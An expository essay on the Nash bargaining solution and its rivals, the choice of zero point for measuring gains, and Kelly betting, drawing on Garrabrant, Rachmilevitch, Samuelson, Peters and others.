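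Rachmilevitch argued in *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian* (2015) that this compromise favours the sum. Whenever the Nash point has the largest minimum, it also has the largest sum, but if the frontier has a corner, it can have the largest sum without the largest minimum. Suppose the frontier runs straight from (0, 1) to (1, 0.7) and then drops vertically. The corner at (1, 0.7) has both the largest product and the largest sum, while the minimum is largest at about (0.77, 0.77). Rachmilevitch also considered units in which each party's largest possible gain is 1. The Nash point then lies between the point with the largest sum and the point that maximizes the average of the sum and the minimum.

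Rachmilevitch later showed that the Nash division can fall on either side of a midpoint between the utilitarian and egalitarian divisions. Two people divide a pie of size 1, and each gets less utility from each additional bit of pie than from the last. The midpoint is the division at which utility minus marginal utility is equal for both people. At the Nash division, the ratio of marginal utility to utility is the same for both. If that ratio is below 1, the Nash division lies on the utilitarian side of the midpoint, and if it is above 1, on the egalitarian side. For utilities of x^α and x^β, where x is each person's own share and the exponents are different numbers between 0 and 1, the ratio is α + β. Exponents of 0.3 and 0.5 put the Nash division on the utilitarian side, and 0.5 and 0.8 put it on the egalitarian side.

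This measure depends on counting the whole pie as one unit. If we count it as 100 slices, marginal utility is utility per slice, the ratio is a hundredth as large, and both examples fall on the utilitarian side. The Nash point lies between the two rules either way, but which one it is closer to depends on how we measure closeness.

With three parties, the Nash point can even fail to lie between the utilitarian and egalitarian points. Suppose three people would get utilities of 6, 3 and 1 from a whole pie, and proportionally less from a smaller share. The largest sum is at (6, 0, 0), the largest minimum gives everyone 2/3, and the Nash point is (2, 1, 1/3). The second person gets more at the Nash point than under either of the other rules. *Egalitarianism, utilitarianism, and the Nash bargaining solution* finds a related failure: when new options become available, the Nash solution can lower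 the sum or the minimum without raising the other, but only if there are three or more parties. Garrabrant's theorem still holds in these cases because it only requires the rules to agree in specially chosen units.

### Preferences and welfare

Those units are also the theorem's main weakness as a reconciliation. They come from the Nash point itself, so someone who already has a common unit has no reason to adopt them. Many utilitarians believe they have one, at least in principle, because they add up welfare. Anthony DiGiovanni raised this in the comments on Garrabrant's post, which begins by describing a utilitarian as someone who wants to satisfy everyone's goals. DiGiovanni wrote that if somebody kicks a puppy without my knowledge, it thwarts my goals but doesn't lower my welfare. DiGiovanni also doubted that most utilitarians would feel obliged to make paperclips if 99.99% of all agents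 wanted paperclips and nothing else.

Oesterheld replied that writers on social choice, the theory of group decisions, nearly always use "utilitarianism" to mean preference satisfaction, since preferences give utility functions a firm foundation that numerical measures of happiness lack. Garrabrant agreed that the post should have carried a disclaimer. The paperclip case is also an objection to the product. If every agent is equally likely behind the veil, the paperclip makers account for 99.99% of the exponent, and changing units doesn't reduce that share.

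Another commenter objected to the word "egalitarian". Maximizing the minimum is the decision rule behind Rawls's theory of justice, and people dispute whether that theory is egalitarian.

Preferences over gambles can also diverge from what seems fair. Kıbrıs imagines the European Union negotiating with a candidate country over the candidate's tariff t on European goods, which can range from 0 to 1. If the utilities are 1 − t for the Union and t for the candidate, the Nash solution is a tariff of 1/2. If the candidate is more averse to risk, with a utility of √t, the tariff falls to 1/3. The candidate still wants the highest tariff it can get, and gets a lower one only because it is cautious about gambles, so it would do better to hide that caution. This result is acceptable in a theory of bargaining, since cautious negotiators may well settle for less, but using the Nash solution as a rule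 for fair division needs a defence that the veil of ignorance does not supply.

### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

Contraction independence is the most disputed of Nash's conditions. Suppose the frontier runs straight from (0, 1) to (0.75, 0.75) and then straight to (1, 0). The Nash point is (0.75, 0.75). Now suppose the feasible set expands so that the frontier runs straight from (0, 1) to (1, 0.7) and then drops vertically. Whatever utility the first party receives, the second can now get at least as much as before. Yet the Nash point moves to (1, 0.7), which lowers the second party's utility from 0.75 to 0.7.

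Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced contraction independence with a condition that rules this out. The condition requires that a party not lose when the feasible set expands and the other party's largest possible gain stays the same. This condition and Nash's other three allow only one solution for two parties, which gives each the same fraction of their largest possible gain. In the example, both parties get 0.75 before the expansion and about 0.77 after it.

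The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is scale-invariant, so it gives Cookie Monster and Oscar no advantage either. In effect, it sets everyone's largest possible gain to 1 and then maximizes the smallest gain. This does not generally maximize the sum in those units. After the expansion, for example, its total is about 1.54, compared with 1.7 at the Nash point. People who want the same outcome to maximize both the sum and the minimum in some common unit have a reason to choose Nash's solution, while those who think that better opportunities should never hurt a party have a reason to choose Kalai and Smorodinsky's.

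### Side payments

Both solutions depend on which deals are available. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, a LessWrong post, describes Alice and Bob dividing 100 tokens. Alice can exchange each token for one cent, and Bob can exchange each for $10 million. If they can only divide tokens, both solutions give them 50 each, so Alice gets 50 cents and Bob gets $500 million. If they can also pay each other, Bob can take all the tokens, collect $1 billion and pay Alice half of it. Bob does as well as before, and Alice has $500 million instead of 50 cents. The even division was Pareto-optimal only because the feasible set left out payments.

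One commenter thought $500 million was too much for Alice, because that share ignores how differently the two can use the tokens. Another argued that Alice should expect no more than $1, the most the tokens alone could bring. The reply was that neither gets anything without the other's agreement, so they contribute equally to the billion dollars and should share it equally. Nash had reached the same answer for bargainers who value money in proportion to its amount. In his solution, they choose the deal with the largest total gain, and then one pays the other until their profits are equal.

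In such cases, maximizing the sum is enough to choose the deal, and the product only determines how the proceeds are divided. Alice's willingness to sell a token for $5 million shows that Bob will pay more for it than she needs to receive. That is enough for a trade, but it does not show how much each of them would enjoy the money, so it does not establish, as the post claims, that the two can compare their utilities. The equal split also requires both to value money in proportion to its amount. If Alice's utility were the square root of her payment while Bob's stayed proportional, the Nash solution would still give Bob all the tokens, but Alice's share would fall to a third of the billion, as the cautious candidate's tariff did.

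## The zero point from which gains are counted

Nash's product multiplies gains, so we first have to decide what the gains are measured from. In 1950, Nash measured them from the outcome if no deal is reached, which he took as given. When someone chooses for others behind a veil of ignorance, there may be no negotiation that could break down. The zero point then has to be chosen some other way, and different choices can lead to different decisions.

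### Proportions and differences

A change increases the product of two parties' gains if it raises one gain by a larger factor than it lowers the other. Changing the units of a gain doesn't affect these factors, but moving its zero point does. An increase from 5 to 6 is 20%, but if the zero point is 100 units lower, the same increase is from 105 to 106, which is less than 1%. The effect on a sum depends only on the difference, which is 1 in both cases. Maximizing a product therefore requires a zero point for each party but no common unit. Maximizing a sum requires only the common unit, and maximizing the minimum, as Garrabrant points out, requires both.

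This is consistent with Nash's condition of scale invariance. If we add 10 to all of someone's utilities, the utility of having no deal also rises by 10, so the gains stay the same. They change only if we count from a different outcome.

*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) treats a person's rival moral theories as bargainers, weighted by the person's confidence in each. In one example, Abdullah has to choose among four grant proposals. He is undecided between a theory on which all sentient animals matter and one on which only humans do.

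| Proposal | Value if all animals matter | Value if only humans matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Local eradication of a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research on rats | −50 | 0 |

Suppose Abdullah has equal confidence in both theories and counts each theory's gains from the lowest value it gives any of the four proposals. These values are −50 and 0. Cash transfers have the largest product, 60 × 10 = 600, just ahead of disease eradication with 65 × 9 = 585. The rat research is worse than disease eradication on both theories, so it was never a serious option, but removing it changes the lowest values to 10 and 0. Disease eradication then has the largest product, 5 × 9 = 45, while cash transfers score 0. Lotteries between proposals do no better in either case.

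Moving from disease eradication to cash transfers always raises the humans-only theory's gain by 11%. The other theory loses less than 8% of its gain if gains are counted from −50, but all of it if they are counted from 10. A low zero point therefore puts a party at a disadvantage, because its losses become a smaller share of its gain. The values sum to 24 for disease eradication and 20 for cash transfers, so disease eradication has the higher sum from either zero point. Multiplying the humans-only values by 6 would put cash transfers ahead, by 70 to 69, but would not change which option has the higher product.

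Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that it is better to look for the worst values only among Pareto-optimal options. They also consider a "random dictator", who gives each theory its favourite proposal with a probability equal to Abdullah's confidence in that theory. This puts the zero point at 15 and 5, and the largest product then comes from a lottery with a 7/9 chance of disease eradication and a 2/9 chance of leaflets. Moral theories don't really negotiate, so no fact about failed talks can settle where the zero point should be. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest choosing whichever zero point makes the method's recommendations satisfactory.

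### What happens if talks fail

Real negotiators do have something to fall back on, but they can influence what it is. Imagine two business partners who can share $100 if they agree, and who value money in proportion to its amount. If they would have a and b dollars without a deal, the Nash solution gives the first partner

50 + (a − b)/2

With nothing to fall back on, they get $50 each. Now suppose the first partner can smash $20 worth of the other's equipment at a cost of $10. If both believe the threat, a is −10 and b is −20, and the first partner gets $55 without smashing anything. In this example, a threat increases a partner's share if carrying it out would hurt the other partner more than the one making it. If the second partner can also do $30 of damage at a cost of $5, and both make their threats, the first partner's share falls to $42.50.

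Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his bargaining theory to cover threats. Each party first commits to a threat, and the two then bargain from the outcome that carrying out both threats would produce. Once talks have failed, a party has no reason to carry out a threat that would also hurt itself, so something has to bind the parties to their threats. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, gave this theory a firmer foundation and applied similar reasoning to parties who deal with each other repeatedly, where enforcement is much less of a problem.

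This is plausible as a prediction of what hard bargainers will agree on, but much less attractive as a rule for choosing on other people's behalf, because it rewards those people for being dangerous.

With three or more parties, it is unclear what counts as failing to agree, since some of them may still reach a deal without the rest. Suppose three people can share $120 if they all agree. Alone, each gets nothing, but the first two could make $60 together and take $30 each. If we treat $30 as the zero point for each of those two, $60 is left to divide equally among all three, and the shares are $50, $50 and $20.

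Ray and Vohra (2024) instead treat the pair's threat to leave as a constraint on the deal and do not subtract its value from anyone's payoff. An equal division gives the pair $40 each, which is more than they could get by leaving, so the threat has no effect. If the pair could make $90 by leaving, they would reject an equal division because they could have $45 each.

*Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games* lets every group choose a joint threat. If the parties can pay one another, two axioms lead to a settlement closely related to the Shapley value, which pays each person the amount they add when they join the group, averaged over every order in which it could assemble. In the $60 example, the Shapley value is also $50, $50 and $20. The third person's share therefore depends on whether we count an alliance that never forms towards the zero point or treat it only as a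 limit on the deal.

### What each could get alone

Another option is to count from what each party could get without the others. This could be what a party can guarantee itself whatever the others do, or what it would have if they left it alone. The two partners can guarantee themselves only −$30 and −$20, since each might smash the other's equipment, and counting from those amounts gives the first partner $45. Counting from what each would have if left alone makes both zero points $0, and the partners share equally.

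Garrabrant suggests a zero point closer to being left in peace. It would be an achievable "default world", so that everyone can do at least that well at the same time, and an understanding of boundaries might help to define it. The idea of boundaries comes from *«Boundaries», Part 1* (Critch, 2022), where a boundary separates a living system from its surroundings, as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence or a national border does. Critch argues that a fixed fallback, such as the home many people can go back to, makes sense only if something protects it from what happens in the negotiation.

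To find the fallback, Critch would first ask whether a strong physical boundary already exists. If not, a social convention may protect the parties. If there is no such convention either, we can ask whether they would have agreed behind a veil of ignorance to respect each other's boundaries. Threats to smash equipment then no longer affect the division, but a refusal to cooperate still does, because staying at home crosses nobody's boundary. The approach works for groups of any size, although we would still have to decide whether two people who could trade do so in the default world.

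The main weakness is that people often disagree about the boundaries. As Critch notes, wars usually involve crossing an existing border and settling where the new one will be. Counting gains from present borders rewards whoever won the last war, and counting from earlier ones requires choosing a date. In a comment on the post, Vladimir Nesov pictured each failed bargain leading to another within tighter and less comfortable boundaries. Critch's appeal to the veil of ignorance may also be circular. To predict what people would agree to behind the veil, we need a way to weigh their interests, and if we use Nash's product for that, we already need a zero point.

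### The worst imaginable state

Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura avoided negotiation altogether in *The Nash Social Welfare Function* (1979). They counted everyone's gains from an "origin", one of the worst states for all that we can imagine, and looked for a way to rank options for society as a whole. They imposed four conditions:

- Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does society.
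- Anonymity: it does not matter which person holds which preferences.
- Independence and neutrality: society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank lotteries among those options and the origin, and not on what the options are called.
- Continuity: the social ranking does not jump.

Only the product of gains over the origin satisfies all four. Consider two people, Ann and Ben. If Ann is indifferent between option Y and an even chance of option X or the origin, her gain from X is twice her gain from Y. We can therefore use lotteries with the origin to find ratios of gains, and only these ratios can affect how society ranks two options. Suppose Ben's gain from X is half his gain from Y. If we swap the two people and the names of the options, the situation is unchanged, so society must be indifferent between X and Y. The product of gains is also the same for both options. Any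 third option that both people prefer to X must then rank above Y.

Nobody can move this zero point with a threat, and the conditions apply to any number of people. But the rule can recommend an outcome that leaves someone worse off than walking away would, so not everyone would always accept it.

The distance to the origin also affects how much each person's preferences count. If Ann is 1,000 units above the origin and Ben is 500 units above it, a change that takes 1 unit from Ann and gives Ben 1 unit raises the product from 500,000 to 500,499. For such small changes, the product behaves almost like a weighted sum in which one of Ben's units counts twice as much as one of Ann's. People who dread the origin more, compared with what is at stake, thus have less influence. The method needs no common unit, but the choice of origin largely determines how people's gains are weighed against each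 other, as a common unit would.

### No money

When dividing money, having none seems an obvious zero point. Threats do not change it, and it is equally clear for any number of people. But we still have to say which money we mean. Suppose two siblings inherit $100,000 to divide between them, and both value money in proportion to its amount. One already has $100,000 and the other has nothing. If we count gains from no inheritance, the product of their gains is largest when each gets $50,000. If we count from no wealth at all, the product is largest when the poorer sibling gets the whole inheritance, which leaves both with $100,000.

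### Where products break down

Even with an agreed zero point, every product is zero if one party cannot gain from any option. Gains of (100, 100, 0) and (1, 1, 0) then tie, although two people much prefer the first option and the third person is indifferent. Garrabrant's theorem about sums and minimums excludes this case by assuming that everyone can gain at the same time.

Losses cause a different problem, because two negative numbers have a positive product. If two people lose 3 and 4, the product is 12, which is higher than the product of 10 when they gain 2 and 5.

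A party with a very small gain can also have great influence, because doubling a tiny gain counts as much as doubling a large one. Counted in dollars, gains of $100 and 1 cent have a product of 1, while gains of $51 and 2 cents have a product of 1.02. The rule would therefore take $49 from one person to give the other an extra cent.

The usual way to handle losses is to consider only options in which nobody loses. This makes sense in bargaining, where anyone can refuse, but in public decisions it gives everyone a veto. A flood barrier that protects 999 households and slightly spoils the view from one more would be ruled out unless the others compensated that household. This restriction also doesn't help when someone can't gain at all.

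For that case, we can first maximize the number of people who gain, and then maximize the product of their gains. Under this rule, the tiniest benefit to one more person outweighs everything else, so gains of (0.001, 0.001, 0.001) beat (100, 100, 0). The rule can also require common units again. For example, gains of (4, 3, 0) and (4, 0, 2) each benefit two people, and the products of their gains are 12 and 8. If we measure the third person's utility in units half as large, the second product becomes 16 and the ranking reverses. We could avoid this by picking one of the largest groups of people who can gain together and comparing products only within that group, but the choice of group is arbitrary.

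Adding a small constant to every gain prevents ties at zero, but the resulting ranking also depends on units. With a constant of 0.1, gains of (2, 1) score 2.1 × 1.1 = 2.31 and beat gains of (10, 0), which score 10.1 × 0.1 = 1.01. If we measure the second person's utility in units a hundred times as large, the gain of 1 becomes 0.01, the first score drops to about 0.23, and (10, 0) wins. Adding the constant lowers everyone's zero point slightly, so losses larger than the constant still produce negative factors. An extremely small constant again gives priority to the number of people who gain, while a very large one brings the ranking close to that of a simple sum.

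### Probabilities and wealth

Probabilities avoid most of these difficulties. They are never negative, and zero means the same thing in every application, so Bayesian updating and Thompson sampling don't require choosing a zero point. Very small values still have great influence, since raising a probability from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as raising it from 0.4 to 0.8. A forecaster who gives probability 0 to something that then happens still gets the worst possible score, however good the other forecasts were. This is easier to defend than a tie between all public policies, because Bayesian updating can never raise a probability of 0, and the forecaster can avoid the problem by not assigning 0 to anything that might happen.

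The zero point is less clear for money. Someone with $20,000 in student debt and no savings has negative wealth, which has no useful geometric expectation. If we count future earnings, the same person may be worth a million dollars. But adding any large fixed amount to wealth removes most of the rule's caution. For someone with $1,000 in savings and $1 million in expected earnings, losing $500 halves the savings but lowers the combined total by only 0.05%.

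## Kelly betting as shares held by possible selves

Kelly betting maximizes the geometric expectation of wealth. The usual defence of it applies to people who bet repeatedly and reinvest their winnings. Garrabrant also defended it for a single bet, by treating the bettor's possible future selves as part-owners of the money.

### The Kelly formula

Suppose a bettor can win b dollars for every dollar staked and believes that the chance of winning is p. Staking a fraction f of wealth multiplies that wealth by 1 + bf after a win and by 1 − f after a loss. The expected logarithm of the multiplier is

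p·ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p)·ln(1 − f)

This peaks where a slightly larger stake would add as much to the first term as it takes from the second:

pb/(1 + bf) = (1 − p)/(1 − f)

Solving for f gives the Kelly fraction,

f = p − (1 − p)/b

A negative result means the bettor should decline the bet. At even odds, b is 1 and the formula becomes 2p − 1, so someone with $100 betting on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time should stake $20 on heads.

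| Stake on heads | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | Arithmetic expectation | Geometric expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| $10 | $110 | $90 | $102 | $101.52 |
| $20 | $120 | $80 | $104 | $102.03 |
| $40 | $140 | $60 | $108 | $99.76 |
| $100 | $200 | $0 | $120 | $0 |

The arithmetic expectation rises with every extra dollar staked, so someone who maximizes it bets everything and has a 40% chance of ending with nothing. Staking twice the Kelly amount gives a slightly lower geometric expectation than not betting.

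Kelly (1956) derived the rule in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* while looking for a practical meaning for the rate at which a noisy channel carries information. Kelly imagined a gambler who hears the results of baseball games over an unreliable private wire while bets are still open. At fair odds, the maximum growth rate of the gambler's money equals the wire's transmission rate.

Kelly also considered bets with many outcomes. If the bookmaker takes no commission, a gambler can get the whole stake back for certain by betting suitable amounts on every outcome. The best policy is then to bet all one's money, divided among the outcomes in proportion to their probabilities, whatever the odds. For a gambler with $100 and the 60% coin, that means $60 on heads and $40 on tails. At even odds, the tails bet cancels $40 of the heads bet, leaving $20 on heads. If heads paid $2 for every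 dollar staked and tails paid 50 cents, the same two bets would leave the gambler with $180 after heads and $60 after tails. The formula's stake of $40 on heads alone gives the same result. In evolutionary biology, this rule gives the share of seeds that should germinate each year when rain is uncertain.

### Possible selves as owners

Garrabrant derived the $60 and $40 differently. Before the coin lands, the bettor is deciding for two possible selves, one who will see heads and one who will see tails. The heads-self is 1.5 times as likely to exist, so a dollar in that self's hands counts for 1.5 times as much. A bettor who maximizes expected money therefore bets all $100 on heads, which Garrabrant describes as seizing the tails-self's money for the greater good. Alternatively, each self can own a share of the money equal to its probability. The heads-self then bets $60 on heads and the tails-self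 bets $40 on tails, which leaves the bettor with a net $20 on heads.

Nash bargaining between the two selves gives the same answer if each self's utility is proportional to its money and is measured from a baseline of $0. At even odds, every dollar one self gains is a dollar the other loses, so their fortunes, h and t, always add up to $200. The weighted product h^0.6 · t^0.4 is largest when they split the $200 60 to 40, into $120 and $80, which is the result of a $20 bet on heads.

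The result depends heavily on the zero point. If each self counted its gains from the $100 it would have without a bet, neither could gain unless the other lost, so they would never agree to bet, however biased the coin.

### Wealth as a measure of trust

Garrabrant illustrates a useful property of proportional shares with three bettors, here called Hal, Tess and Marge. Hal has $100 and thinks the coin has a 60% chance of heads. Tess also has $100 but thinks it has a 90% chance of tails. Marge has $200, knows what the other two believe, and considers them equally likely to be right, so she gives tails a 65% chance.

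At even odds, Hal bets $20 on heads and Tess bets $80 on tails, for a net bet of $60 on tails. Marge also bets $60 on tails. We can therefore treat Hal and Tess as one bettor with their combined money and average belief without changing the net bet. This would fail if all three maximized expected wealth, because Hal and Tess would bet $100 each on opposite sides, for a net bet of zero, while Marge would bet her whole $200 on tails.

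Now suppose the coin lands heads. Hal has $120 and Tess has $20, a ratio of 6 to 1. Hal had given heads a probability of 60% and Tess 10%, so by Bayes' rule Marge now considers Hal six times as likely as Tess to be right. Her new probability of heads is 6/7 · 0.6 + 1/7 · 0.1, or about 53%, and she bets $8 of her remaining $140 on heads. Hal and Tess keep their original probabilities, so Hal bets $24 on heads and Tess $16 on tails, for the same net bet of $8 on heads. Their shares of the money, 6/7 and 1/7, equal Marge's new probabilities that each is right.

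Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, proved this for prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens. When all the traders follow the Kelly formula, the price that balances buying and selling is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. If Hal and Tess had traded only with each other, a share in heads would have cost 35 cents. After heads, Hal would have had $171.43 and Tess $28.57, which is 6 to 1 once more. Each trader's wealth changes by the factor

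(trader's probability for what happened) / (market's probability for it)

and Bayes' rule changes the probability of a hypothesis by the same factor.

No trader can end up with more than all the money in the market, and this limits how much worse the market's forecasts can be than any trader's. A forecast's log score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, and Bayes' rule follows from maximizing this score. If a trader starts with a share w of the money, the market's total log score can be at most ln(1/w) lower than that trader's. With 100 traders who start with equal money, the market's total is never more than about 4.6 below the best trader's, over any number of rounds, even if an adversary picks the outcomes.

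Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated 100 traders with fixed, random beliefs. After an event had happened in 10 of 15 rounds, traders who put its probability near 2/3 held most of the money. The distribution of wealth almost exactly matched the beliefs of a Bayesian who started with no idea of the probability. In the model, traders learn nothing from the price. This is unrealistic, because a trader who respected the others' opinions would bet less.

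### When the bookmaker takes a cut

The $60 and $40 stakes work because opposite bets cancel at no cost. If a winning bet paid only 95 cents per dollar staked and both selves still bet their shares, the bettor would end up with $117 after heads or $78 after tails. Cancelling $40 on each side and betting only the remaining $20 on heads would give $119 or $80, so each self would be $2 better off.

The selves could also divide the savings differently. With b = 0.95, the Kelly formula gives a stake of about $17.89 on heads, which leaves $117 after heads or $82.11 after tails. Compared with betting on both sides, the tails-self gets the entire benefit. This is the Nash solution when both selves count from no money, though it hardly looks like an even-handed compromise. If they counted instead from the $117 and $78 that they would have without a deal, the Nash solution would be a stake of about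 $20.36, which is more than they would bet with no commission. Garrabrant's derivation gives Kelly betting in this case only because it fixes the zero point at no money.

With more outcomes, a Kelly bettor may bet on one that loses money on average. Suppose that horse A has a 50% chance of winning and returns $3 per dollar, including the stake. Horse B has a 30% chance and returns $3.20, and horse C has a 20% chance and returns $2.50. A dollar bet on B returns 96 cents on average, but Kelly's method still puts about $31 of every $100 on A and $12 on B, and keeps the rest. Betting on A alone has a geometric expectation of at most $106.07, and adding the bet on B raises it to $107.92. Someone who maximizes expected wealth would not bet on B, but in Garrabrant's picture the self for whom B wins also has a claim on the money.

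### Betting many times

The standard argument for Kelly betting does not involve possible selves. If someone starts with $100 and stakes everything on each of 100 flips of the earlier coin, which multiplies the stake by 1.5 or 0.6, their arithmetic expectation is about $13,150. Yet 50 heads and 50 tails leave 52 cents, and the chance of finishing ahead is about 14%. A few very lucky sequences account for the high average. The Kelly fraction for this coin is a quarter of one's wealth. At that stake, the arithmetic expectation after 100 flips is only about $346, but 50 heads and 50 tails leave $186.

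Wealth after many such bets is a product, so its logarithm is a sum. By the law of large numbers, the average change in the logarithm per bet approaches its expected value, so the gambler with the highest expected change has the fastest-growing wealth in the long run. Kelly concluded that a gambler who uses the Kelly fraction will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of anyone who uses a different fixed fraction, and stay ahead.

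Breiman's *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961) extended this to strategies that vary from bet to bet. In the long run, no strategy outgrows Kelly's, and any that doesn't come close to it falls behind without limit. Kelly betting also reaches a sufficiently distant target in the shortest expected time.

All of this assumes that the gambler reinvests the winnings. Kelly imagined a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest what he wins. He should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest arithmetic expectation, because his gains add up instead of multiplying. A deadline can also change the answer. Someone who has $100 and needs $200 after one toss of the 60% coin should stake everything, because a $20 stake can't get them to $200.

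### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson accepted the mathematics but denied that it shows how people ought to bet. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, first published in 1971, Samuelson (2011) argued that being almost certain to end up richer than others is not the same as having the highest expected utility. For people whose utility is a power of wealth, Kelly betting is wrong over any number of rounds and never becomes a good approximation to the best strategy.

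Someone whose utility is the square root of wealth, betting on the 60% coin at even odds, maximizes expected utility by staking 5/13 of their wealth (about 38%) each round, however many rounds remain. Over 100 rounds, this strategy multiplies expected utility by about 7.1, while Kelly betting multiplies it by only 4.4. The gap widens with more rounds, even though the Kelly bettor becomes ever more certain to be the richer of the two. This is because the bolder bettor's fortunes in the rare cases where they are ahead are large enough to outweigh all the other cases.

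Samuelson (2011), in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, repeated the point in an essay written almost entirely in one-syllable words. He conceded that the Kelly bettor will almost surely "beat me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk". William Ziemba, who worked on Kelly investing for decades, agreed that Samuelson's objections were theoretically correct. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, reported simulations of 700 successive favourable bets, each with an average profit of 14% of the stake. In the worst of 1,000 runs, a Kelly bettor lost more than 98% of the starting money. Ziemba still considered the method extremely valuable to investors who understand this risk.

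Samuelson's argument refutes the claim that a long horizon makes Kelly betting rational for everybody. It doesn't show that Kelly bettors are making a mistake, since they may care about growth or have logarithmic utility.

### Ergodicity economics

The physicist Ole Peters thinks the mistake lies with expected utility theory. A quantity is *ergodic* if its average over time, for one person, equals its average over all the possibilities at one moment. Wealth in the coin game is not ergodic, because its expectation grows while the wealth of a player who keeps staking everything shrinks. In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, Peters (2019) argued that an expectation averages over parallel copies of the decision-maker, and that nobody can share money with their "multiverse clones". He would have people maximize the growth of their own wealth over time, which means maximizing the expected logarithm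 of wealth if gains multiply, and expected wealth if gains add up. People who seem cautious by temperament may then be responding sensibly to their circumstances.

*The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (Peters, 2011) acknowledges that the recommendation for multiplying gains is mathematically equivalent to the logarithmic utility function that Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738. The new claim is that growth, rather than psychology, explains the logarithm.

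Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, replied that expected utility theory makes no assumption about time. It applies to one person making one choice, and nobody has to receive the average it calculates. They also gave a counterexample to maximizing growth. Process A divides a fortune of $10,000 by 1,000 in each of three rounds, which leaves a thousandth of a cent. In each round, process B has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dividing the fortune by 10^200,000, and otherwise multiplies it by 10. Process A has the higher average growth rate, but almost everyone would choose process B, which gives a 99.97% chance of $10 million. The example counts equally against logarithmic utility and geometric expectations of wealth, because all three treat a near-total loss as almost infinitely bad.

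*'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (Toda, 2023) compares how much of their wealth investors would hold in shares under ergodicity economics and under expected utility theory. If shares return 5 percentage points more than a safe asset on average, with a volatility of 20%, maximizing growth requires investing 0.05/0.2² = 125% of one's wealth, which means borrowing the extra 25%. Expected utility theory divides this figure by the investor's risk aversion, so someone with a risk aversion of 2 would invest 62.5%. The theories agree only when risk aversion is 1, which corresponds to logarithmic utility. Toda also argues that ergodicity economics does not address harder problems, such as how much to spend and save over a lifetime, and makes few testable predictions.

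Such cases do exist, though, and Toda's portfolio example is one. Meder, Rabe, Morville and colleagues (2021) ran another test in Copenhagen, reported in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*. They had the same people choose among gambles for fixed sums and among gambles for fixed proportions of their wealth. The choices fitted a nearly linear utility function in the first setting and a nearly logarithmic one in the second, as Peters had predicted. Commenting on an earlier version, Doctor and colleagues objected that only 10 of the 312 choices in each setting, picked at random, counted towards a final payment. Proportional gambles are also harder to assess, which could explain the extra caution. The result suggests that people adapt to the kind of gamble they face, but it doesn't show that they ought to maximize growth.

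### A single bet, and counting the logarithm twice

Long-run growth gives no reason to choose any particular stake on a single coin flip. Kelly admitted that if the game ended after a fixed number of bets, the right stake would depend on how the gambler valued a fortune compared with being broke. Expected utility theory covers single bets, but under it the Kelly stake is optimal only for people with logarithmic utility.

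Garrabrant's argument applies to a single bet without that condition. Suppose each self's utility is the square root of its wealth. The weighted product of the selves' utilities is then the square root of h^0.6 · t^0.4, which is largest at the same stake as before. By Garrabrant's argument, this person should therefore stake 20%, rather than the 38% that maximizes expected utility.

This result depends on accepting that possible selves own shares. Garrabrant compares maximizing expected wealth to giving everything to a utility monster, because the money ends up in less and less probable futures and nobody can transfer it to the others. But Doctor and colleagues' reply to Peters is relevant here too. Only one of the possible selves will ever exist, and someone can care about a probability-weighted total without expecting anybody to receive it.

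People who already have logarithmic utility pose a further difficulty. If their possible selves bargain, they maximize the expected logarithm of the logarithm of wealth. Garrabrant adds a dollar to wealth to avoid infinite values at zero, so utility is ln(1 + wealth). With $100 and the 60% coin, an ordinary maximizer of this utility stakes $20.20, but the bargaining selves stake just under $17. The bargaining stake also depends on the arbitrary amount added, rising to just over $18 if that amount is one cent instead of one dollar.

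Garrabrant was not sure about going this far. Garrabrant thought people's utilities are bounded and so cannot really be logarithmic. Someone who reports logarithmic preferences may only be noticing an instinct for Kelly betting, in which case the second logarithm repeats a correction already made. Another reason against the smaller stake is that a person who keeps betting this way will almost surely end up with less than a Kelly bettor in the long run.

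### Fractional Kelly

Many gamblers stake only a fixed part of the Kelly amount, often half, because the full amount produces violent swings. Ziemba's simulations show how much safety this buys. Everyone started with $1,000:

| After 700 bets | Full Kelly | Half Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Median wealth | $17,269 | $8,043 |
| Lowest wealth in 1,000 runs | $18 | $145 |
| Runs ending at $500 or less | 84 | 10 |
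| Runs ending above $100,000 | 166 | 1 |

Beygelzimer and colleagues found that betting a fraction λ of the Kelly stake is equivalent to betting the full Kelly stake with a different probability. If the market's probability is m, the Kelly fraction is (p − m)/(1 − m). Multiplying this by λ gives the same result as replacing p with λp + (1 − λ)m, a weighted average of the bettor's belief and the market's. For the 60% coin at even odds, the half Kelly stake is $10, which is also the full Kelly stake for someone who believes heads has a 55% chance.

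Deferring to the market makes a large difference when opinions are far apart. The LessWrong post *Never Go Full Kelly* gives the example of the 2020 US presidential election, before which betting markets gave Joe Biden about a 60% chance and FiveThirtyEight gave him about 90%. Under the Kelly formula, anyone who fully trusted FiveThirtyEight should have bet 75% of their wealth on Biden. The post suggests half Kelly for people who know as much as the market but know different things, and less for those who know less. In a comment, Abram Demski pointed out that betting a fraction of Kelly in this way is the same as betting full Kelly after learning from the market price.

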